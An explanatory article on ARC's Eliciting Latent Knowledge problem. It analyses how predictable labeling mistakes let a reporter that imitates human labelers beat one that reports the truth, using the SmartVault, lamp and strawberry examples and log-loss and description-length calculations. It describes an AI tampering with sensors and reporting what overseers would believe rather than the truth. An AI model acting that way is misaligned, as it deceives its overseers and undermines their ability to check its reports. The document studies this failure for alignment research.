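# How predictable mistakes in human labels favor a model that predicts the labeler over one that reports the truth

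## What are the two reporters, and how are they trained?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), describes a solution as a training strategy that yields a capable and honest system. Honest here means that the system accurately reports its beliefs, including those about things its developers cannot observe.

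People can reward only the answers they are able to judge. A system can earn that reward by telling the truth or by telling people what they would have concluded anyway. Which of the two it learns to do in training depends partly on how good the human answers are.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and has actuators (motors, doors and traps) that can stop a thief. Its owner can watch the room on camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. At the core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People have rated samples of this predicted footage, and another model has learned to predict their ratings. A planner searches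 over many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted footage should get the highest rating.

Nothing in this arrangement refers to the diamond itself, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently complex plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

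The missing fact should still be somewhere inside the predictor. If the camera is going to show a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, a model that correctly predicts the footage presumably represents the fact that the tampering will happen. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means to "know" such a fact, but they treat a case as clear when some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact and the predictor's accuracy depends on that tracking. They also limit themselves to straightforward questions. In the comments under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that the thief's method may be impossible for people to understand, as long as they can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

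Research on existing language models provides some evidence for the premise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a claim was true even when the model's text was misleading. But researchers need known answers to score such predictions, so this work provides little evidence about questions that nobody can check.

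### Training the reporter

ARC's first proposal is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra piece of network, called an output head, that turns the predictor's internal state into an answer to a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Nobody can reliably label the scenes that matter most, the ones that would fool a human, so the proposal uses scenes that people understand. In these, a weak AI runs the vault, with plans simple enough to follow from the video and the list of actions. If it tampers with a sensor, anyone watching would notice.

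One round of training then goes like this. The trainers draw a scene, made up of the footage before the actions, the actions themselves and the footage afterwards. A labeler watches it and poses a question that seems to have an unambiguous answer. The predictor turns the same scene into an internal state, a list of numbers that encodes what it infers to be going on. The reporter receives the question and this state and gives an answer, which the labeler scores: zero for a good answer, a positive number for a bad one. Averaged over scenes, the scores make up the loss, the number that training reduces:

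L(reporter) = average over training scenes of the penalty for the reporter's answer

Gradient descent does the reducing. It changes the reporter's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

The training distribution is the range of scenes the trainers draw from and how often each kind appears. The loss measures performance only on that range. How a trained model behaves on other kinds of scene is called generalization. The proposal depends entirely on it, because the reporter learns from scenes that humans can follow and its owner needs it for scenes that they can't. Christiano and colleagues set aside perverse generalization, such as a reporter that answers correctly until the year is 2022 and then says "banana." They expect regularization, the standard techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated models, to prevent it. They worry instead about a reporter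 that generalizes in a sensible way and still gives the wrong answer.

### How each reporter arrives at an answer

To describe that reporter precisely, ARC supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node represents a variable, such as the location of the diamond or the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies how likely each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every possible combination of values for all the nodes is. Inference means setting the observed nodes to their observed values and calculating the probabilities of the others.

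The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The labeler, who has a different net, sees the whole video and the actions, sets the nodes for both, infers the rest, and answers from the nodes the question concerns. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be far messier. They use this picture because a predictor could work this way and because it lets them say exactly what each reporter does.

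A truthful reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, uses the predictor's net to fill in the human's net with what the human ought to believe. Suppose the human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault," "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country," while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The truthful reporter finds the point that holds the diamond, checks which of the human's categories covers it, and sets the human's node to match.

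A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net. It feeds these into a copy of the human's net and runs the human's inference to compute what a person would believe after seeing them. It then reports the result.

In an easy first example, the weak AI shuts a door too late, and a thief carries the diamond out in full view of the camera. Someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room. The truthful reporter finds the diamond in the thief's pack and answers no. The human simulator infers from footage of the empty pedestal, as a person would, that the diamond is gone, so it also answers no, and the labeler agrees with both.

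In the next scenario, the full-strength planner runs the vault and finds a sequence of actions that looks harmless but corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics that no human knows about. The camera keeps showing the diamond while the thief leaves with it. The predictor's net represents both the corruption and the theft, because it needed them to forecast the footage, so the truthful reporter answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there. The human simulator answers yes because it bases its answer on the video and the harmless-looking actions. An owner who relies on the human simulator will approve the plan, so the planner again benefits from any tampering that people cannot detect.

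The human simulator's error can be a wrong probability rather than a flatly false statement. In one of ARC's numerical examples, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and the actions have some odd feature, perhaps repeated access to one spot in memory. The predictor has learned that this feature brings a 49% chance of tampering, while the human puts the chance at 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of such scenes. A truthful reporter gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault protected the diamond. The human simulator divides the safe-looking cases evenly, because a human would find the two explanations equally likely, and reports a 25% chance of each. This overstates the chance that the diamond is safe by a factor of 25, yet a human would find the answer reasonable.

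Christiano and colleagues also write out both reporters as code for a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only counts of live cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell thing that moves diagonally. The question is always how likely it is that a given object is at a given place and time. Write w for a possible history of the cells, P(w) for the probability the predictor gives it, and h for a history of objects as a human would tell it. Then:

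truthful answer = sum of P(w) over every w that has the object's cell pattern at that place and time

human simulator's answer = sum of P(w) × P_human(h given the counts in w) over every w, and every h that has the object at that place and time

The answer in the first line depends directly on the cells. The second line uses only the counts the cells produce, so two histories with the same counts contribute to it in the same way, even if their cells differ.

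### The tie under perfect labels

Suppose that every label is correct. On each training scene the truthful reporter gives the true answer, which is the label. The human simulator gives the answer a labeler would give, and that is the label too. Both have a loss of zero. The loss advantage, meaning the truthful reporter's loss minus the human simulator's, is therefore zero as well, and collecting more scenes of the same kind cannot change it. (This assumes that the predictor has understood each training scene at least as well as the labelers have. Where it has not, the truthful reporter passes on the predictor's error and pays for it.)

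The loss then can't determine which reporter training produces, so the result depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some models rather than others that fit the data equally well. The best-known bias of neural networks is toward simplicity. Harris and colleagues point to experiments in which networks trained by gradient descent fitted simpler functions earlier in training, and to work suggesting that most of a network's possible parameter settings yield simple functions.

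Either reporter could be the simpler one. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, plus a method of inference, whereas a translator needs only to record how each human concept appears in the predictor's net. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. But the translator grows as the predictor's way of thinking moves away from ours, while the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's net. For a predictor that reasons in atoms or fields, spelling out what counts as a person in the room may be more complex than imitating someone who looks at a video and counts heads. In the Game of Life, for example, a translator must store the full cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules by which humans understand those objects grow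 more slowly. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them also needs a good model of people, which the human simulator might reuse.

A bias toward simplicity could therefore favor either reporter, depending on how the predictor works. ARC counts that uncertainty as a failure of the proposal because it uses a builder-breaker method, in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where the strategy might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might find instead. Even an unlikely story from the breaker rules out the strategy unless the builder can show that the story is inconsistent or implausible. The story must, however, involve a model that understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer while knowing better. The human simulator meets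 this standard. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the report, ARC wrote that it could break every strategy it had thought of so far, and that such failures "may or may not come up in practice." The method tests whether a strategy can fail but doesn't estimate how often it would.

All of this assumes perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues mention in passing that any human mistake would favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake, but they leave further discussion of label errors to an appendix on avoiding data errors. They do so because they see many plausible ways to reduce the error rate, while finding the truthful reporter looks hard even without errors. They add that a method that reliably found the truthful reporter from perfect labels would probably tolerate some systematic error. They acknowledge that other writers see the errors as the core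 obstacle, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier discussed essentially the same failure and focused on data quality.

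## Why does a predictable mistake favor the model that predicts the human?

With perfect labels the two reporters tie, so inductive bias decides which one training produces. A mistake in the labels can break the tie. The trainers made the data by asking people to label videos, so Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels." When the labeler is wrong, the human simulator gives the same wrong answer, and training penalizes only the truthful reporter. Their appendix on data errors specifies that a tie requires zero *systematic* error.

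These passages leave some conditions unstated. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People supply the labels, and the loss falls when the reporter's answer matches the label, whether or not the label is true.
2. In some training scenes the label is false, and the predictor's internal state represents the truth.
3. Something the reporter has access to indicates which scenes those are and what the labeler will say about them.
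4. The reporter's network can represent that pattern, and training can find it.
5. In all other scenes, the human simulator matches the labels at least as well as the truthful reporter does.

It follows that the human simulator has a lower loss than the truthful reporter.

That conclusion only compares two losses. To predict the outcome of training, we must also assume that training ends at the reporter with the lower loss. This assumption may fail when the labels contain few errors, because Christiano and colleagues expect a method with an inductive bias toward the truthful reporter to tolerate some errors.

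### One lamp and 10,000 clips

Suppose the trainers collect 10,000 clips from the SmartVault and ask whether the diamond is in the room in each one. The loss is 1 if the answer differs from the label and 0 if it matches. In 100 of the clips, a glass copy stands on the pedestal under a lamp that makes glass sparkle like diamond. The labelers write "diamond present" for all 100 and label the other 9,900 correctly. The predictor has to forecast the sparkle pixel by pixel, and glass bends light differently from diamond, so its internal state distinguishes the two even under this lamp.

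The truthful reporter answers "no diamond" in the 100 lamp clips, so it matches 9,900 of the 10,000 labels and has an average loss of 0.01. The human simulator matches all 10,000 and has a loss of zero, which gives it a loss advantage of 0.01.

Gradient descent needs a smooth penalty, one that shrinks gradually as the answer approaches the label. With such a penalty, a reporter that already gives the true answer on every clip would have almost no loss on the 9,900 correctly labeled clips, so training on them would barely change it. Nearly all the remaining gradient would come from the lamp clips, which all train the reporter to answer "diamond present" when there is glass under that lamp.

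If the 100 mistakes were instead scattered at random, every clip would have the same 1% chance of a wrong label, and nothing in the clip would help predict the mistake. The best prediction of what the labeler wrote would then always be the truth, so the human simulator would give the same answers as the truthful reporter. Both would match about 9,900 labels and have a loss of 0.01, so the simulator would have no advantage even though the labels would be just as inaccurate as before.

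A human simulator that tried to imitate the scattered mistakes would do worse. If it gave the wrong answer on 100 clips it chose, on average only one of them would be a clip that the labelers had also got wrong. It would match that label but fail to match 99 correct labels and the other 99 mistaken ones, for a total of 9,802 matches. A large network could instead memorize each mislabeled clip and bring its training loss to zero, but that wouldn't help on new clips, and a truthful reporter could do it as easily as a human simulator.

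Some mistakes fall between these two cases. Suppose the glass copy appears under the lamp in 150 clips and fools the labelers in 100 of them, and the reporter can't tell which 100. The truthful reporter still misses 100 labels. A reporter that predicts the more likely label says "diamond present" in all 150 and misses only 50, which halves its advantage. If the copy appears in 400 clips and fools the labelers in 100, the more likely label is the true one, and the advantage disappears for any reporter that must give a single answer. The advantage returns if the reporter gives probabilities and the loss scores them, because the human simulator can then put a 25% chance on "diamond present" where the truthful reporter puts almost none.

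Whether an error is systematic also depends on what information the reporter receives. If labelers make mistakes at the end of a long shift, those mistakes are random for a reporter that receives only the clips, but they become systematic if it also receives the time of each label.

### Yudkowsky's strawberry

An earlier version of the argument relies on this dependence. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI system whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person, User1, places objects on the pedestal, and a second person, User2, labels them by pressing a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry.

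Yudkowsky describes the causes of that label as a chain: a farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, classifies it, and presses the button. The trainers want the system to learn the concept near the start of the chain, but a concept near the end should fit the labels better. A model of what makes User2 press the button already accounts for strawberries, since they are one of the things that make her press it. Unlike a model of strawberries, it can also account for what happens later in the chain, such as User2 mistaking a plastic fruit for a real one.

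In his most striking case, User2 slips on a banana peel, hits the button by accident, and so labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither facts about strawberries nor User2's psychology can explain this label, since she never believed that the scarf was a strawberry. To predict it, a model has to include the control room floor. The error is random to a reporter that sees only the pedestal, but at least partly systematic to a system that understands the whole building. The case also shows that when labels differ from the human's beliefs, a model that predicts the button press fits the labels better than one that predicts the beliefs.

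Yudkowsky adds two points that ARC's short statement lacks. First, a system might understand strawberries early in its development and User2's psychology only much later. Until then it can't represent her mistakes, so the fourth premise fails and the honest concept may fit best. The better-fitting alternative becomes available only once the system is more capable, so good behavior in a weaker system is poor evidence about a stronger one. Second, a system that can gather its own data could test whether "strawberry" means the fruit or whatever User2 takes for the fruit by making a convincing plastic one and seeing whether she presses the button. She would press it, and the result would support the wrong hypothesis. In ARC's proposal the trainers choose the scenes and can try to avoid ones that fool people, but a system that runs its own experiments would look for them.

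He concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the "best possible classifier" of the labels will always pass through User2. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues ask what "best possible" means here. It could mean the model that predicts the training labels best, in which case the claim holds for the lamp clips but fails for perfect labels, which the truthful reporter predicts equally well. It could also mean the most natural or simplest way of predicting the labels, or the model that would predict best if the trainers collected more data. On that last reading, the human simulator would still be "best" even if the trainers removed all 100 lamp clips and left no mistakes in the training set, because it would correctly predict how people label any such clips collected later.

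But training never measures performance on clips that nobody collected. We can use this reading to predict what a network learns only if sophisticated training methods favor models that are accurate over the full range of possible data. Christiano and colleagues say Yudkowsky may have expected this. It is a claim about inductive bias, and they say both alternative readings are consistent with their decision to study inductive bias first.

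Yudkowsky later restated the argument to cover human feedback in general in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors," so the explanation that best predicts their answers also predicts the errors. The third premise above is that the errors are predictable. That they are also compactly describable supports the fourth, because a network can learn a short rule more easily than a long list of special cases. The lamp is an error of this kind. The banana peel is harder to learn from, because one fall supplies only one wrong label, and a system would already need to know a lot about floors and fingers to draw a general rule from it.

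The passage calls this a fact about the environment rather than about the system being trained. The environment does determine which explanation is best, but which one gradient descent finds also depends on the system and the training method.

### Christiano's posts of 2021

Christiano worked on the same problem in a series of posts in the months before ARC's report. In Christiano (2021), *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the "intended model" closely resembles the truthful reporter. The "instrumental model," which predicts the answer that will end up in the dataset, closely resembles the human simulator.

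Christiano already worries there about the instrumental model's possible simplicity and its better fit to mistaken labels, and he states the second worry more strongly than the later report does. He argues that if the trainers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing clever to correct or ignore them, training will converge on the instrumental model however good the inductive bias is, because the bias has a fixed strength while the evidence against the intended model keeps growing. If 1% of labels are wrong in a predictable way, the intended model fails to match 100 labels in 10,000 and 10,000 labels in a million. These mismatches eventually outweigh any fixed preference for the intended model, and the amount of data this takes depends on the size of the preference in bits.

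The same post also argues that only some labeling errors matter. A person glancing around a room to count the chairs overlooks one that is partly hidden. Later viewers of the video overlook it too, so the wrong number stays in the dataset. If the model can't detect the chair, the label does no harm, because the intended model would give the same wrong number. If the model can detect the chair but can't predict that people will miss it, the label still doesn't favor the instrumental model, which can't predict the wrong number either. The label favors the instrumental model only when the model can both detect the chair and understand why people miss it. Christiano therefore gave up on perfect labels and hoped instead for labels "that aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify."

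This helps less as models improve. A more capable model detects more hidden chairs and better predicts how people overlook things, so a dataset that was safe for one model may contain systematic errors for the next.

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) includes predictability in its statement of the problem. The data may contain "predictable errors", and the instrumental model responds to them strategically. One reader of the post pointed out that the label doesn't have to be wrong. Many different sentences can answer a question correctly, and a model that has to reproduce the one a person wrote needs to know how that person thinks and talks. Christiano agreed that one would have to do something clever before honesty could plausibly be the best policy. The model that predicts the human therefore gains an advantage from anything predictable in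 the labels that the truth doesn't determine. Mistakes are the most worrying source of this advantage because the model gains it by saying something false. They are the only source in the lamp example, which allows only two answers.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after joint work with Christiano, assumes for most of its length that both models fit the data perfectly, but warns that a dataset good enough to make this true is "nontrivial" to get. It also describes how human error could affect the honest model even if no label is wrong. An honest model has to learn what words mean, and a simple way would be to extract this from the model of human reasoning that it already has. If that model includes human biases, the simplest way to extract the meanings would copy the biases too. The supposedly honest model would then behave just like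 the one that predicts people.

### A truthful reporter with exceptions

The argument compares two reporters, but training could produce others. One possibility is a reporter that reads the truth from the predictor's internal state and reports it, except that it outputs "diamond present" when that state shows glass under the lamp. This reporter matches all 10,000 labels, so its loss is zero, the same as the human simulator's.

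The lamp clips therefore rule out a reporter that is truthful everywhere, assuming that training reaches the lowest loss, but they don't show that training produces a full model of the human. The human simulator and the truthful reporter with exceptions both fit the data, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. If the lamp is the only exception, adding it is plausibly the smaller change for a network that already translates well. But a general model of how people perceive things might be a more compact way to store thousands of unrelated exceptions.

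The difference matters most in scenes unlike the training clips. When the planner corrupts the camera's memory through unknown transistor physics, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, while the truthful reporter with exceptions reports that it is gone, since no lamp is involved. The truthful reporter errs only in scenes with the lamp. This is still dangerous when a planner searches for the plan with the best rating, because it could find the one that swaps the diamond for glass and switches the lamp on. But the reporter is otherwise truthful, and the owner could in principle find and fix this specific flaw.

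The 100 clips don't determine how far the exception extends. They fit equally well with the narrow rule "say 'diamond present' for glass under this lamp" and the broad rule "say 'diamond present' whenever the picture would convince a person." A reporter that learned the broad rule would in effect be a human simulator, since it would rely on the truth only in cases where people could see it anyway. Yudkowsky anticipated a similar problem in which trainers forbid the system to use its model of User2 when it classifies strawberries. The system might then come to use properties of the object on the pedestal so complicated that they contain an implicit model of User2's reactions.

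Even a reporter that only sometimes tells the truth would be useful to ARC. In a footnote about a different proposal, which penalizes reporters for the amount of computation they use, Christiano and colleagues grant that honesty is unlikely to be *exactly* the best policy. They would be happy to show that the reporter with the lowest loss at least contains a procedure for direct translation. They think the hardest part is finding any question to which direct translation is the answer. A truthful reporter with exceptions contains such a procedure by definition, although someone would still have to separate it from the exceptions to recover it.

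### A simulator that reasons better than the labeler

The other complication is that some data can favor the truthful reporter. In one strategy from ARC's report for getting better data, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who considers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. The operator knows about the tampering and labels the scene accordingly, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong and the truthful reporter gets it right.

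The breaker responds by changing the simulator. The new version still uses the human's Bayes net, but it does the best inference it can instead of copying the human's hasty thinking. It checks all 100 flaws and finds number 9. In these scenes it errs only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and the truthful reporter errs then too, so the two tie again. The transistor attack still defeats the new simulator, because the human's net doesn't include the physics behind the attack.

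Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) defines an idealized reasoner of the same kind. Let q be the question and ω the footage. Let s stand for a possible course of events and O(s) for the footage it would produce, and let P be the human's probabilities. Then:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

An idealized human starts with beliefs about what might have happened, keeps only the possibilities that fit the footage, and answers from what remains. Christiano notes that real people only approximate this, because they make errors and have limited reasoning ability.

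A simulator that reasons better than the labeler doesn't repeat the labeler's careless mistakes, which weakens the argument about label errors. Whether it copies the lamp mistake depends on why the labelers made it. If they know that this kind of light makes glass look like diamond and simply didn't stop to think, the simulator answers "no diamond," disagrees with 100 labels, and has the same loss as the truthful reporter. If no human knows about the effect, even flawless reasoning from human knowledge leads to "diamond present," and the simulator matches every label.

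| Reporter | Labels matched if the lamp mistake is careless | Labels matched if people lack the knowledge | Answer after the transistor theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 9,900 | 9,900 | The diamond is gone |
| Truthful reporter with a narrow exception | 10,000 | 10,000 | The diamond is gone |
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 10,000 | The diamond is safe |
| Simulator with better inference | 9,900 | 10,000 | The diamond is safe |

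Careless mistakes count against the version of the simulator that ARC needs for its harder counterexamples. That simulator reasons flawlessly from human knowledge, so it can't also reproduce every human lapse unless it learns a set of exceptions describing when people are careless. With those exceptions it would match every label, but a truthful reporter that learned the same exceptions would too. Careless mistakes therefore favor neither reporter. Mistakes that come from missing knowledge favor the simulator, because it makes them automatically while the truthful reporter has to learn each one as a special case.

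A reporter could also reason for itself in a way that isn't especially human. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a network trained on perfect answers might learn to work them out from the video without predicting anyone's opinion. The post suggests that this becomes less likely the more human bias shows in the data, since a network that detects the bias can use a model of the people to predict their labels. But its main concern is a reporter that works out answers on its own and ignores what the predictor knows. Trained only on questions that people can answer, such a reporter would never learn to answer harder ones, so it could fail to report the transistor theft even if it had copied no human mistakes.

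Christiano also worries that training will favor his idealized reasoner, because it may be simpler than translation. Removing every careless mistake from the labels would not reduce that advantage.

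## How large is the advantage?

In the lamp example, 100 predictable mistakes among 10,000 labels gave the human simulator a loss advantage of 0.01. That loss counts only wrong answers, but networks usually train on a loss that scores probabilities. With such a loss, the simulator can also gain from labeling mistakes that leave its accuracy unchanged. Christiano and colleagues don't calculate the size of the gain, so the derivations and worked numbers below are this reference's own, except where a source is cited.

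### The advantage in accuracy

Suppose the questions are yes/no and a share ε of the labels are wrong. Let X be all the information available to the reporter, namely the question and the predictor's internal state. Let e(X) be the chance that the label is wrong, given X. The average of e(X) over all questions is ε.

The calculation assumes that X always determines the correct answer, so the reporter can always give it. It also assumes that labelers are equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer is yes or no.

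The truthful reporter disagrees with the label with probability e(X). A reporter that predicts the label gives whichever answer the labeler is more likely to write, so it disagrees with probability e(X) or 1 − e(X), whichever is smaller. The two reporters do equally well when e(X) is at most one half. Above one half, the second does better by 2e(X) − 1. So:

accuracy advantage = average of max(0, 2e(X) − 1)

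The simulator gains only on questions where the labeler is wrong more often than right. When the glass copy appeared in 150 clips and fooled the labelers in 100 of them, e(X) was 2/3 on 1.5% of the clips. The formula gives an advantage of 1/3 × 0.015 = 0.005, which is half the original, as before.

### The advantage in bits

With log loss, the reporter gives a probability for each answer. If it gives probability q to the answer the labeler wrote, its loss on that question is log2(1/q) bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 0.0145 bits for 99%, and 6.64 bits for 1%.

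A truthful reporter does best on this loss if it allows for the error rate. If it can't tell which labels are wrong, its best policy is to give the true answer a probability of 1 − ε, so that its confidence matches how often the labels are right. Statisticians call such confidence calibrated. Its average loss is then:

h(ε) = ε log2(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log2(1/(1 − ε))

This is the entropy of the error rate. It measures how uncertain we are about whether a given label is wrong when we know only how often labels are wrong.

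An ideal predictor of labels gives each answer exactly the probability that the labeler will write it, given X. Since X determines the true answer, the only open question about the label is whether it is wrong, and the loss on that question is h(e(X)). The average of this over all questions is H(E|X), the uncertainty about the error E that remains once we know X. A human simulator reaches it by copying the labelers perfectly, including their rate of error on each kind of scene. Subtracting gives the loss advantage:

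loss advantage = h(ε) − H(E|X) = I(E; X)

I(E; X), the mutual information between the error and the input, is the average number of bits that X provides about whether the label is wrong. It is zero when the error is random, meaning that X provides no information about it, and positive otherwise. Mutual information therefore measures how systematic the error is.

Suppose there are 100,000 labels and 1% of them are wrong. The truthful reporter has the same loss, 0.081 bits per label, however the errors arise. The simulator's loss depends on how well X predicts them:

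| Pattern of errors | Simulator's loss per label | Loss advantage per label | Total over 100,000 labels | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 0 | 0.081 bits | 8,080 bits | 1 percentage point |
| Confined to a recognizable 2% of questions, half of them mislabeled | 0.020 bits | 0.061 bits | 6,080 bits | None |
| Random | 0.081 bits | 0 | 0 | None |

In the middle case, the simulator recognizes 2,000 risky questions. It gives each answer a probability of one half on those questions, losing one bit per question, and is certain everywhere else. Its total loss is a quarter of the truthful reporter's. If each reporter must pick one answer per question, both match 99,000 labels, so a trainer who tracked only accuracy would see no difference between them. When the simulator answers "50%" about a glass copy that the predictor has identified as glass, it is hedging rather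 than stating a falsehood, but the answer is still wrong.

### When the assumptions fail

A truthful reporter may be more confident than the labels justify. If it gives the true answer a probability of 99.99%, each wrong label adds 13.3 bits to its loss, and its total loss rises from 8,080 bits to 13,300. If it gives the true answer 100%, the first wrong label makes its loss infinite. Random errors cause this extra loss too, so this part of the predictor's advantage doesn't come from predicting anyone's mistakes. A truthful reporter can avoid the extra loss by adjusting a single number, the probability it gives the true answer, but its probabilities then describe how often the labels agree with that answer. A predictor may be 99.99% sure that the diamond is gone while the reporter reports 99%. An owner who knows the error rate can correct for this.

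Errors may also fall mostly on one answer. The labelers under the lamp mistake glass for diamond, never the reverse. If half of the 100,000 clips contain no diamond, the 1,000 errors are 2% of that half. The truthful reporter can then learn to be certain when the diamond is there and 98% confident when it isn't, which reduces its loss to 7,070 bits. The advantage shrinks by about an eighth, because it is now only the information that X gives about the error beyond what the true answer gives.

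Free-text answers change the numbers much more. Suppose labelers word a correct answer in one of eight equally common ways, and each labeler's choice is predictable. A reporter that predicts the wording saves 3 bits per label, about 37 times the saving from predicting which labels are wrong when the error rate is 1%. A truthful reporter could make the same saving, since predicting the wording doesn't require giving false answers. But it would have to learn a good deal about how the labelers write, and a reporter that already contains a model of the labelers needs less additional machinery to predict their mistakes.

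### Weighing bits of loss against simplicity

The simulator's 8,080-bit advantage in fit has to outweigh any inductive bias that favors the truthful reporter, for instance because it is simpler. The minimum description length principle measures both fit and simplicity in bits, by adding two code lengths. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines these as the length of the code for a function, which doesn't depend on the data, and the length of the code for the training data given that function.

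*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a two-part message. A sender and a receiver both have the clips, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a description of a reporter, then uses that reporter's probabilities to encode the labels. A label that the reporter gave probability q takes log2(1/q) bits, which is its log loss. The best reporter makes the whole message shortest, so a more complicated one is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds.

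Now suppose that k of N labels are wrong and that the mistakes are fully predictable. The simulator saves N × h(k/N) bits. For small error rates this is close to:

saving ≈ k × (log2(N/k) + 1.44) bits

The 1.44 is 1/ln 2. It comes from the small amount of doubt that the truthful reporter must attach to every correctly labeled clip.

Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the truthful reporter. With a million labels, the saving reaches 10,000 bits at about 860 errors, which is fewer than one label in a thousand. With other amounts of data the break-even point moves:

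| Labels | Predictable errors needed to outweigh 10,000 bits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 860 | 0.086% |
| 10 million | 650 | 0.0065% |
| 1 billion | 440 | 0.000044% |

The number of errors needed falls slowly as the number of labels grows, because each mistake penalizes a truthful reporter more when mistakes are rarer and it has become more confident. The tolerable error rate falls faster than the number of labels rises. Between the first row and the last, the labels increase 10,000-fold and the rate drops about 30,000-fold.

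The figure of 10,000 bits is only an illustration. It equals 1,250 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph of plain text. The real difference in description length between a model of human perception and a translator could be far larger, and either could be the longer one. If the simulator took a megabyte more to describe, and 1% of labels had fully predictable errors, it would take about 99 million labels to outweigh the difference. A yes/no label can't save more than one bit, so a million labels can never outweigh a difference of more than a million bits.

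The length of a network's description depends on the code used to write it. Urdshals and colleagues choose a code that reflects the network's own tendencies. A function gets a short description if it occupies a large share of the space of possible parameter settings, because its parameters can then be specified with little precision. If the simulator takes 10,000 more bits than the reporter in this code, its region of parameter space is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power of 10,000.

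They also tested a related measure of complexity on the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models that scored as more complex tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, the relationship was linear over much of training. So researchers can estimate something like description length for real networks. But these experiments compared language models at different stages of training, not two reporters that answer the same questions in different ways.

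### Exceptions or a full simulation?

The comparison so far leaves out the truthful reporter with exceptions, which can match the same mistaken labels. Its description consists of the truthful reporter's description plus a rule for each kind of mistake. Suppose a rule such as "say 'diamond present' for glass under this lamp" takes 200 bits. The predictor already represents the glass and the lamp, so the rule only has to identify them and change the answer.

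With a million labels and 1,000 mistakes, a rule saves about 10 bits for each mistake it covers, so it shortens the total message once it covers more than about 20 mistakes. The table gives each reporter's total message length for three ways the 1,000 mistakes could arise. The totals leave out the bits needed to describe the plain truthful reporter, which would be the same in every case.

| Source of the 1,000 mistakes | Truthful reporter | Truthful reporter with exceptions | Human simulator |
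|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kinds, 200 mistakes each | 11,400 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 5 kinds with 100 each, 50 kinds with 10 each | 11,400 bits | 7,200 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100 kinds, 10 mistakes each | 11,400 bits | 11,400 bits | 10,000 bits |

In the first case, five rules remove every mismatch using 1,000 bits, so a full model of the labelers would use more bits without removing any more mismatches. In the last case, no kind of mistake is common enough to justify a rule, so the reporter with exceptions is the same as the truthful reporter. The simulator predicts all 100 kinds of mistake with one model of how people see, and has the shortest message.

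The middle case, with a few common illusions and many rare ones, is probably closer to how people make mistakes. Adding the five common rules to the truthful reporter takes 1,000 bits and leaves a loss of 6,200 bits on the other 500 mistakes. The simulator needs fewer total bits than the plain truthful reporter but more than the reporter with exceptions, because predicting those 500 mistakes doesn't save enough to offset the extra bits the simulator requires.

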